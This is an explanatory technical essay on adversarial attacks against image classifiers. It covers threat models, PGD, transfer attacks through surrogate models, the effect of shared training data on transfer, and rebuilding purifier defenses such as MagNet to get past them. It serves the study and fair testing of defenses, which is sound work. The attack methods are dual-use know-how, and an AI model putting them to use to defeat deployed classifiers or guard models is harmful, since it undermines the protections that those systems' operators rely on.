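# Testing adversarial defenses whose components share training data with the model under attack

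## The model, the defense and the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The usual illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda. An image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) labels the original correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, and the classifier gives the picture a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced such an input for every network and sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every picture in one batch of altered photographs as an ostrich.

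The alteration works because the attacker fits it to the model; random noise is far less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet a model still labeled about half of them correctly. Alterations fitted to the model were about a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how changes this small can have such a large effect. If a model only computes a weighted sum of its n input numbers, the attacker can move every number by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by εmn. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε at 8/255 and an average weight size of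 0.1, the sum grows by about 9.6, though no number has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same method to work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) groups most defenses into three approaches. The builder can train the model itself to classify adversarial examples correctly, add a separate classifier that detects and rejects them (a detector), or clean the input before the model receives it (a purifier). The paper also counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, so their original tests must have been too easy. Detectors and purifiers are often trained models themselves. The counterpart for language models is the guard model, a classifier that screens prompts or answers. Builders commonly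 train such a component on the same data as the model it protects, which raises the question of whether anyone can test the combination fairly.

### A classifier behind a purifier

A picture x goes through the purifier g first and the classifier f labels the result, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) writes its defended systems the same way, with h for the classifier. The classifier is the target model, whose output the attacker wants to change, and the purifier is the defense component.

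In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) built a system of this kind. Their purifier is a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The system first adds enough random noise to the incoming picture to mask the attacker's alteration, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise, which should leave something close to the clean original. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. The classifier alone correctly labelled 95.19% of the clean test pictures and 0.00% of the attacked ones. Adding the purifier changed these figures to 92.41% and 90.08%.

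How much the last number is worth depends on who did the attacking.

### The threat model and its measures

A threat model states the conditions under which a defense is meant to work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

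Here x′ is the altered picture and y is its true label. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, so that f(g(x′)) ≠ y, while a targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label t, so that f(g(x′)) = t.

The usual limit on capability is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars measure the distance between two pictures. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is commonly 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean distance. Real attackers have no reason to respect either limit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2019 paper but still consider working within such limits a useful exercise, because a defense that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

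Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, give formulas for the two standard scores. Let A be an attack that turns each test picture xᵢ into an altered one within the budget, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Over N test pictures, for the system f(g(x)):

Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(g(A(xᵢ))) = yᵢ ]

Attack success rate = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ f(g(xᵢ)) = yᵢ and f(g(A(xᵢ))) ≠ yᵢ ]

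M is the number of pictures that the system labels correctly when nobody attacks. The second formula is for untargeted attacks; for targeted attacks, the success rate is the share of all N pictures that the system labels t. Robust accuracy and attack success rate don't add up to 100%. Suppose a system labels 9,200 of 10,000 pictures correctly without an attack and 9,000 correctly under attack, and the attack turns no wrong answer into a right one. Robust accuracy is 90%, while the attack success rate is 200 out of 9,200, or about 2.2%.

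Evaluating a detector also requires its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it rejects, because a detector that rejects everything would stop every attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested two detection schemes on CIFAR-10, a dataset the schemes' designers had made no claims about. Catching 70% of the adversarial pictures meant rejecting 40% of the clean ones.

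The standard attack in this field is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the yardstick. A model's loss L is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss tells the attacker which way to nudge each pixel to make it grow fastest. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

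x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(g(x′)), y)) )

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the harmful direction, and Π then brings the picture back inside the budget if the step took it outside. After some number of steps, the attacker checks the label. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

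That is still a conjecture about what a search will find, and the search can miss adversarial examples. Nobody can check every x′ within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. An attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the attack was badly run, and the score is the same in either case.

### What the attacker knows

The PGD formula contains both f and g, so an attacker needs the weights of both networks (the numbers set by training) to compute its gradient exactly. A white-box attacker has these weights. A grey-box attacker knows the defense's design and training procedure, but not its weights. A black-box attacker has neither network's weights, but may have some data, the ability to send inputs to the system and observe its outputs, or both.

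An attacker without the weights can use a transfer attack. He trains a surrogate, which is a model or defense that stands in for the real one. He then runs PGD on the surrogate and sends the resulting pictures, unchanged, to the real system.

A defense-blind attacker may have every weight of f, but he ignores the purifier g and follows the gradient of L(f(x′), y). The opposite is an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defense under test.

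The 90.08% robust accuracy for Purify++ comes from a defense-blind attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which approximates the gradient through the purifier and averages over its randomness, and robust accuracy was 83.33%. The two figures aren't quite comparable. The adaptive test took a lot of compute, so they ran it on 512 images, where clean accuracy was 89.91%, lower than in the other test. That difference may explain part of the gap in robust accuracy.

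Carlini and Wagner found a much sharper contrast when they tested a detector proposed by Gong and colleagues. The detector was 98% accurate against defense-blind attacks on handwritten digits. But when Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into a single function and attacked that, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the alteration rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. In their 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the defense-blind setting and call surviving it a bare minimum.

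Papers use the word "grey-box" for two quite different attackers. In *MagNet*, a defense built from autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), Meng (2017) uses it for an attacker who knows everything about the defense except its weights. Zhang and colleagues use it for the defense-blind attacker, who has the whole classifier but doesn't know that the purifier is there. Guo and colleagues had already used it this way in 2017. A claim of "grey-box robustness" can therefore describe a fairly demanding test or a very easy one.

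The other labels are also used inconsistently. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls the defense-blind attacker "black-box". Meng's "blackbox" attacker knows the classifier completely and lacks only the parameters of the defense. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, a "gray box" attacker has limited knowledge of the target model, such as its training data. Readers can only be sure what an attacker had access to by checking the details of each experiment.

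### Three datasets and four meanings of "the same data"

An attacker may have data as well as model weights. In the system f(g(x)), the builder trained the classifier f on a dataset D_f and the purifier g on a dataset D_g. The attacker has his own dataset, D_a, on which he can train surrogate models. Data overlap is the share of training examples that two models have in common. If D_f and D_g each contain 50,000 images and 25,000 of those are in both, the overlap is 50%.

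D_a gets less attention than weights do, and experiments that look alike can differ in it. Meng's grey-box attacker has the defense's training set. Carlini and Wagner's nearest equivalent, the "limited-knowledge" attacker, knows how the detector was trained but not the exact training examples, and so trains a substitute on a separate set of similar size and quality. Dong and colleagues assume that the training data is available for their transfer attacks. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, sorts the possibilities into the target model's own training data, other samples from the same distribution, and data from elsewhere.

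The phrase "trained on the same data" is loose as well, and can mean four things.

Sharing training data may mean training on the same examples. Zhang and colleagues trained their diffusion model and their classifier independently on one dataset, so the two training sets are identical (D_g = D_f). The two networks still have different weights and perform different tasks.

Sharing training data may mean only sharing a distribution. The two sets then have no picture in common but come from the same source by the same process, as when someone splits a collection at random. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves this way and trained networks on each. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled the other, so a lack of overlap is a poor reason to call two models unrelated.

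Two models may also share pretrained weights. Builders often start from a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset, then fine-tune it. If a language model and its guard model both start as copies of the same pretrained network, both carry the effects of its training data, whatever the builder adds afterwards. Comparing only the added data would miss this shared training data.

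The last meaning concerns attack examples made against the same target. For Gong and colleagues' detector, the builder trains a classifier f on a set of pictures, attacks it to make an adversarial version of each one, and trains the detector to tell the originals from the altered copies. Half of D_g therefore consists of pictures made by attacking f, and they depend on f's weights and the choice of attack.

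To imitate the builder, an attacker needs the dataset itself if the defense and the model share training examples, but only more pictures of the same kind if they share a distribution. He may be able to download any shared pretrained weights for free; Fenaux and Kerschbaum list pretrained models as public. To reproduce the attack examples exactly, he would need the target's weights and the builder's attack settings.

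### Why builders share data

Defenses usually share training data with the classifier for a good reason. A purifier has to turn an odd picture into a normal one, so it needs some model of what normal pictures look like for that classifier. The best available sample of them is usually the classifier's own training set. Meng's autoencoders, for example, learn to reproduce normal examples with little error, and the defense treats a large error as a sign that an input is abnormal. If the autoencoders were trained on pictures of some other kind, they would reproduce the classifier's ordinary inputs badly, and the defense would start rejecting inputs from honest users.

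Image quilting, one of the defenses that Guo and colleagues tested, rebuilds each incoming picture from a database of small, clean patches, so that no pixel the attacker changed reaches the classifier. The database held a million patches from the training set of ImageNet, the large photograph collection they used in all their experiments.

### Two ways for a test to be unfair

A test can overstate robustness, most often because the attacker is weak, and a defense-blind attacker is the weakest in regular use. A less obvious cause is test material that the component has already seen in training. If the test pictures were also in D_g, a purifier may restore them better than it would restore new ones. A detector trained on the output of one attack may do well against that attack and badly against others. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that using one attack for both training and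 testing is likely to overestimate robustness, even when it is the strongest attack known.

A test can also understate robustness by giving the attacker data that no real attacker would have. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier and a purifier on its own private scans. If a tester gives D_g to the attacker and then breaks the system, the test shows what would happen if the scans leaked. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure the risk from outsiders who have never seen the scans.

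How far the tester should go depends on what the builder claims. Carlini and colleagues say a defense meant for security should be tested against a threat model that "realistically models some adversary", though they also hold to the old rule that a design should not need to stay secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum for the attacker, who should know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the system. The paper lists training data among the things a defender might reveal or keep secret, but does not include it in the minimum.

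An overstated score can lead someone to deploy a broken defense, whereas an understated one may lead them to discard a useful one. A white-box test avoids much of this difficulty, since an attacker who can compute the gradient through f and g directly has little need for their training data. Training data matters most when the weights are secret. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concluded from their survey that information about the training data or the training process can then make up for much of what the attacker lacks and yield attacks almost as potent.

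## How attacks transfer between models, and how much shared data matters

An attacker who lacks a system's weights can compute an attack on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the target. Whether it does depends on how similarly the two networks respond to small changes in an image. A short calculation makes this dependence precise and shows where training data can affect it.

### What a surrogate's gradient is worth

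Let L_s be the surrogate's loss and L_t the target's, both for the picture x and its true label. The attacker takes one step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

x′ = x + ε · ∇L_s / ‖∇L_s‖

If the step is short, the target's loss changes by roughly the step multiplied by the target's own gradient, which gives

L_t(x′) − L_t(x) ≈ ε · ‖∇L_t‖ · cos θ

Here ‖∇L_t‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, the attack improves the target's answer.

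With ε at 0.5, a gradient norm of 4 and a cosine of 0.3, which puts the gradients about 73 degrees apart, the target's loss rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. An attacker with the target's own gradient has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by 2.0. A random step of the same size would change the loss by only about 0.04, up or down, because in a picture of 3,072 numbers a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.018 with any given gradient.

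Most experiments use an ℓ∞ budget, under which the attacker moves every input value by ε according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The effect on the target then depends on how often the two models' gradients agree in sign. If all entries of the target's gradient have the same magnitude and 60% of the signs agree, the other 40% cancel most of the gain, leaving a fifth of the gain from using the target's own signs.

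Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identified the same two factors, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. They added a third, the variance of the surrogate's loss. A complex surrogate tends to have a bumpy loss, and the attacker's search can end on a bump that other networks lack, even if they are the same kind of classifier trained on a different dataset. They tested this on classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, using handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, and found that simpler surrogates typically worked better.

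In early measurements, Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a linear classifier whose weights they had kept very small during training. These digits produced error rates of 48.1% and 47.0% on two small neural networks, while random noise about twice as large produced error rates of only 5.0% and 4.3%. Digits altered to fool one of the neural networks produced an error rate of 6.6% or 20.3% on the other, depending on which network they were altered to fool, though these alterations were smaller than those made for the linear classifier.

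The attacker's training data can affect only the surrogate, through the bumpiness of its loss and the cosine between its gradient and the target's. It does not affect ε or the norm of the target's gradient. So shared data helps the attacker if training on the same images aligns the surrogate's gradient more closely with the target's.

The formula describes a single short step, while PGD takes many, and both gradients change along the way. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures alignment at every step of attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with and without randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient. For all eight pairs of surrogate and target, resizing changed the average alignment along the path in the same direction as the target's loss and the attack success rate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that gradient similarity and the surrogate's smoothness correlate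 strongly with attack success, more so than the surrogate's accuracy does.

### Why separately trained networks align

The formula doesn't explain why two networks trained separately, from different random starting weights, should have similar gradients at all. The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature φ that turns a picture into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

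E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ ≥ 0

A feature can be predictive but fragile. A faint texture that appears more often in pictures of cats than of dogs could be one example. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using such a feature, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the pixels slightly.

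*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises the evidence. Networks trained only on adversarial pictures, each given the attacker's label, classified new, natural pictures well. A person would have called the training pictures mislabelled, but the alterations evidently contained features found in real pictures with that label. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed the fragile features from the training pictures, the resulting networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate.

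On this account, two networks trained on the same kind of pictures will learn many of the same fragile features, even if they share no pictures. That would explain why attacks transferred between networks trained on disjoint halves of the handwritten digits. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports a similar pattern in sensor data, where the surrogate's targeted attacks worked better on target models that did better on the surrogate's ordinary test set.

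*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the claim that fragile features are real properties of the data, and compares these features across training paradigms. If a fragile feature is useful only to networks trained in a certain way, transfer should depend on whether the models share a training method as well as a data distribution.

There is also an argument that a surrogate trained on the target's exact pictures should have a real advantage over one trained on similar pictures. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that a typical input to an image classifier has around 150,000 numbers, and that it is hard to collect enough pictures to represent a distribution with that many dimensions. On this view, two samples from one source behave like two somewhat different distributions, and the networks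 trained on them learn different internal representations.

### Varying the overlap

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested how much data and class overlap matters to transfer. They objected that most studies of transfer assume the attacker has the target model's exact training data but knows nothing about the model itself. In practice, they note, many companies discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data.

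Reducing the overlap between the surrogate's training images and the target's can also leave the surrogate with fewer images overall, which makes the effect of overlap hard to isolate. Richards and colleagues avoided this by training every model on half of the original dataset. The surrogate and target trained on different halves at 0% overlap and on the same half at 100%. They also tested 25%, 50% and 75% overlap.

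Richards and colleagues also varied how many classes the surrogate and the target shared. They trained each model on half of the classes in a dataset, using the same architecture for both. The attacker ran PGD for 1,000 steps on the surrogate and could not query the target. The researchers measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy, averaged over five training runs from scratch for each combination.

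The four datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of somewhat larger photographs).

| Dataset | Correlation of attack success with shared data | Correlation of attack success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
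| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Richards and colleagues had expected all of these correlations to be positive, but on CIFAR-10 the attack worked better with no shared images than with all of them shared. They say they don't know why. A correlation measures only how consistently attack success rises with overlap, so a value of 0.82 could reflect a large effect or a small one.

Overlap may matter most when networks learn the quirks of individual pictures, an explanation that Richards and colleagues did not test. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have 5,000 and 6,000 training pictures per class, whereas CIFAR-100 has 500 and Mini-ImageNet about 600. The networks also trained for 20 passes over CIFAR-10 and 10 over Fashion-MNIST, but 200 over each of the other two. A network that sees a few hundred pictures of a class 200 times has more opportunity to learn their quirks, and a surrogate trained on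 the same pictures would learn them too. Four datasets are too few to confirm this, particularly as the network architectures differed between them.

Results also varied widely from run to run when the models shared few classes. An attack can succeed on the surrogate by pushing one breed of dog towards another, which doesn't help if the target has no label for the second breed. Richards and colleagues therefore designed a masked version of PGD. At each step, the attacker multiplies the surrogate's class scores by a random mask that hides some of the classes, then computes the change to the picture. The attacker does this for 100 masks and averages the changes, so that the attack doesn't depend on the target having any particular class.

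With the masked attack, the number of shared classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose smoothly with the amount of shared data. This is the best evidence in the study that data overlap itself helps an attacker. Masking also reduces the number of tests needed, because a tester can run the attack only for the case of few shared classes and no shared data, and treat the result as a lower bound on the success of attackers who share more with the target.

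A repeat of the Mini-ImageNet experiment used adversarial training on both sides, training each network on adversarial examples made against it. The adversarially trained targets were less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The size of this difference was almost uncorrelated with the amount of shared data (0.0136). That correlation concerns the effect of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that shared data stopped helping the attacker.

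### Could the large budget explain the result?

Richards and colleagues allowed the attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but don't state the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the budget was about 77/255, almost ten times the usual 8/255. If they standardised the values first, as many researchers do, it was closer to 20/255 for colour images. A large enough change can make any network misclassify an image, whatever its training data, and the results would then overstate transfer.

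Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested how the budget affects transfer. They ran seven attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, and sent the altered images to three undefended ImageNet classifiers with other architectures. At a budget of 16/255, the best attack fooled the three targets 71.9% of the time on average. At 4/255, this fell to 14.3%. The same attack still fooled the ResNet-50 96.4% of the time, so the low transfer rate was not due to the attack failing on the model it was run on.

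Wang and colleagues conclude that large budgets can make transfer look stronger than it is. The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't prove this by itself, because the transfer formula also predicts a fall, since an attacker with a quarter of the budget gains only about a quarter as much loss. A distortion of 16/255 also doesn't automatically make models misclassify an image. Plain PGD at that budget fooled the three targets only 6.2% of the time.

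Their targeted test is more convincing. When the attacker had to produce one chosen wrong label at 16/255, the best average success rate was 11.7%. General damage to a picture rarely produces a chosen label, so it may account for a good part of the 71.9%. But targeted attacks are harder in any case, so these figures don't show the exact share.

Richards and colleagues used the same perturbation budget at every level of overlap, so general damage should have added a similar amount of success everywhere. That is more likely to hide an effect of overlap than to create one, so the budget probably doesn't explain the correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The weak and negative correlations on the two simpler datasets are less secure. The damage was also not total, since one combination on Mini-ImageNet that beat all its neighbours cut the target's accuracy by only 35 points. Still, the absolute success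 rates are weak evidence about attacks that a person wouldn't notice, and repeating the experiment at 4/255 could well give different correlations.

### Attacks with no pictures in common

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, compared full overlap in training data with no overlap. They built two datasets, A and B, from ImageNet photographs, with no picture in both. Each dataset has 15 broad classes. Ten of these classes appear in both datasets but contain different species or types. For example, the "bird" class includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B.

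They trained surrogates on A, on B and on the whole of ImageNet, and attacked targets of a different architecture at 16/255. They used two attacks, both of which aim for a chosen label. One is a variant of PGD that carries momentum from step to step and uses only the surrogate's final output. The other, their own, also changes the surrogate's internal activations so that the image resembles the chosen label's class at several inner layers. The table gives the share of images that received any wrong label, then the share that received the chosen one.

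| Target trained on | Surrogate trained on | Momentum attack: any wrong label / chosen label | Inner-layer attack: any wrong label / chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (same pictures) | 29.9% / 19.2% | 80.9% / 77.8% |
| A | B (no shared pictures) | 34.8% / 11.4% | 74.4% / 56.2% |
| A | All of ImageNet | 12.6% / 2.7% | 47.8% / 37.5% |
| B | B (same pictures) | 33.5% / 21.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
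| B | A (no shared pictures) | 37.8% / 11.7% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| B | All of ImageNet | 16.4% / 3.3% | 48.8% / 36.3% |

Removing all the shared pictures lowered the inner-layer attack's success rate by 5 to 7 percentage points when any wrong label counted, and by 15 to 22 points when only the chosen label did. The momentum attack's success rate fell by almost half when only the chosen label counted, but the attack caused slightly more errors overall. Losing the overlap therefore mainly hurts attackers who want a particular wrong label. These drops probably overstate the effect of overlap, because the species changed along with the pictures and five of the 15 classes differed.

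Surrogates trained on all of ImageNet did much worse than surrogates trained on none of the target's pictures, even though ImageNet included the target's entire training set. The ImageNet surrogates were trained on 1,000 narrow classes, while the target was trained on 15 broad ones. In this experiment, training surrogates on a similar task helped the attacker more than having the target's pictures.

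Jalwana and colleagues list 18 earlier attacks and find that researchers had tested nearly all of them on surrogates and targets with overlapping training data. To collect new data for their own test, they downloaded about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google's image search, then trained surrogates on 2, 14 or about 25 classes. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into "universal" alterations, which are meant to work on any picture so that the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time. The targets were standard ImageNet classifiers.

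Jalwana and colleagues crafted attacks on three groups of surrogate models with about 25 classes, and these attacks cut the targets' accuracy by 53.9, 57.1 and 58.1 percentage points. When the surrogates were ImageNet models with the same architectures, the cuts were 57.8, 67.5 and 71.9 points. The team concludes that shared data and classes lead researchers to overestimate how well attacks transfer.

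The gap of 4 to 14 points mixes two causes, because the ImageNet surrogates had both the target's pictures and all 1,000 of its classes. The number of classes can matter a great deal even without shared data. For one group of surrogates, going from 2 classes to about 25 raised the accuracy drop from 33.6 to 53.9 points. Some pictures may also have been in both collections, since ImageNet's pictures came from the web too. Still, an attacker with a search engine and no access to the target's training set could remove more than half of the target's accuracy.

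### How the target was trained

Sharing a dataset can also have little effect on transfer. The classifiers in Wang and colleagues' budget check all perform the same ImageNet task, but at a perturbation budget of 4/255, the best attack on the ResNet-50 transferred only 14.3% of the time. Sharing a training method can have a larger effect.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) obtained standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures. For the main comparison, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and attacked 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

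| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching from standard to adversarially trained surrogates cut the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 percentage points. The targets and clean images were the same, so the difference comes from the surrogates. It is larger than any loss Inkawhich and colleagues found when they removed all the shared images, though the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

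A difference in the features networks rely on may explain why attacks built on a standard surrogate transfer poorly to an adversarially trained target. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on features that an attacker can easily reverse. A standard surrogate's gradient points largely along those features, so attacks that follow it have little effect on the target. Attacks built on another adversarially trained network transfer better because that network also relies on features that are harder to reverse.

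The budget of 16/255 is a reason for caution here too. At 4/255, Wang and colleagues found the same trend but much lower transfer rates. PGD on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, PGD transferred 5.8% of the time on average. That rate is not negligible, because even with the networks' own gradients, PGD succeeded on only 14.2% to 42.0% of pictures. In the strongest case, an attack computed on one network fooled another 13.6% of the time, about a third of the success rate with the second network's own gradient. They also found much higher transfer rates between purifiers, which matter for an attacker who rebuilds a defense.

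### What is left for overlap to explain

Exact overlap in training data is probably one of the weaker causes of transfer. Attacks can transfer well between models that share no training images if their data distributions, classes and training methods are similar. Attacks from a surrogate trained on all of the target's images can still transfer poorly if the surrogate learned a different task. Overlap does seem to help somewhat, especially when the attacker is aiming for a particular wrong label, and perhaps when the training set is small. The best evidence for this is the masked attack, but it comes from one study with a very large budget.

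Withholding the exact training set therefore does little to hinder an attacker who is allowed to gather similar pictures or have the defense label them. How easily real attackers can gather such pictures varies. The opposite mistake may be worse. A tester can give the attacker every training picture and still report a robust accuracy that is far too high, because the attacker trained an ordinary surrogate against an adversarially trained target.

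All of these overlap experiments use one classifier to craft attacks on another. A purifier has a different task from the classifier behind it, and none of the experiments varies how much training data a purifier or detector shares with the attacker's copy of it. Measuring the effect of that overlap would require the equal-sized training sets used by Richards and colleagues, a perturbation budget nearer to 4/255, and a surrogate that includes the defense component.

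## Rebuilding the defense from the same data

An attacker who can't get a purifier's weights may still be able to train a similar purifier. A classifier alone is a poor surrogate for the defended system f(g(x)), where g is the purifier and f is the classifier, because g may remove alterations that were developed without a purifier. If the surrogate also includes the attacker's version of g, the attacker can search for alterations that survive purification.

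The attack takes four steps. The attacker gathers pictures, either the builder's own training set or others like them. He trains one or more copies of the component on them, ĝ₁ to ĝₘ, following the published design. He then puts each copy in front of the classifier f and looks for one altered picture that raises the average loss over all these combinations:

maximize (1/m) Σⱼ L(f(ĝⱼ(x′)), y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

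Finally, the attacker submits x′ unchanged to the real system, which computes f(g(x′)). The copies can have different weights from g as long as they respond to small changes in roughly the same way, just as one classifier's gradient has to align with another's for an attack to transfer between them. An attacker who also lacks f has to train a stand-in for it, which makes the attack harder. In the experiments on MagNet and on diffusion purifiers, the attacker always has f, and only g is secret.

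MagNet is fairly easy to copy because it trains only on ordinary pictures and needs no attack examples. It is also small, with only a few hundred weights in each autoencoder in the main CIFAR-10 tests, judging by the layer sizes Meng gives.

### MagNet's eight autoencoders

MagNet uses one autoencoder as a purifier, which replaces each input with its reconstruction. It uses others as detectors, which reject an input if the reconstruction error is large or if the classifier's output changes too much between the input and its reconstruction.

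Meng first tested MagNet against attackers who did not know about the defense. The strongest attack available was Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. MagNet correctly classified or rejected 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 images altered this way. When the attacker had the purifier's weights, every adversarial example fooled MagNet.

Meng expected this, since any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples and an attacker with all the weights can search for them. Meng proposed a remedy from cryptography. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows its design, because the attacker lacks the key and can do no better than try keys one by one. Trained weights could serve as the key. The defender would train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session, or even for each picture. This works only if the attacker can't predict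 the choice and pictures made against one autoencoder rarely fool another.

To test the idea, Meng trained eight autoencoders with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They trained separately for 3 passes over the data, then together for another 10 passes with this loss:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x)), with α = 0.2

Here aeᵢ(x) is the output of autoencoder i, ā(x) is the average output of all eight, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two pictures. The first sum penalises poor reconstructions, while the second rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average. The eight therefore differ because of this training as well as their random starting weights.

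The attacker in this test knew all eight autoencoders and tailored the attack pictures to one of them. The table shows the share of these pictures that the system still classified correctly.

| Attack computed on | Defender uses the same autoencoder | Defender uses one of the other seven | Defender picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 92.1–93.3% | 81.1% |
| B | 0.0% | 92.0–94.0% | 81.4% |
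| C | 0.0% | 91.3–93.4% | 80.8% |
| D | 0.0% | 92.2–93.6% | 81.3% |
| E | 0.0% | 90.5–93.3% | 80.3% |
| F | 0.0% | 91.8–94.1% | 81.3% |
| G | 0.1% | 91.0–92.8% | 80.5% |
| H | 0.0% | 92.5–93.9% | 81.7% |

The last column follows from the other two. The attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and fails almost completely otherwise, so accuracy is about seven-eighths of 92.6%. If the pattern held for larger collections, a defender with a hundred autoencoders would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy to correct guesses.

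But this was a weak attack. The ℓ2 attack was written for a single network, so Meng removed the detectors and kept only the purifier. The attack also has a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which the wrong label must beat the right one before the attack counts as finished. Meng notes that a larger margin needs a larger alteration but transfers better. Meng set κ to 0 because MagNet relies on its detectors to catch high-confidence pictures, so testing the purifier alone on such pictures would have been unfair to the defense.

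At κ = 0, the attack searches for the smallest change that puts the wrong label barely ahead, so almost any difference between two autoencoders can restore the correct label. The attack seems to have hardly transferred at all. Accuracy on attacked pictures was 90.5% to 94.1% when the autoencoders differed, but the same autoencoders gave only 88.7% to 89.3% on the ordinary test set. An attack is unlikely to have improved the classifier, so the two sets of figures probably come from different pictures, perhaps because the attack only used pictures that the classifier already labeled correctly.

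The test also didn't include the obvious next step, an attack on every autoencoder in the collection at once. Meng had written that an attacker who couldn't predict the defense's choice of autoencoder would have to fool all of them, but each attack in the table targets only one.

### Carlini and Wagner's 32 copies

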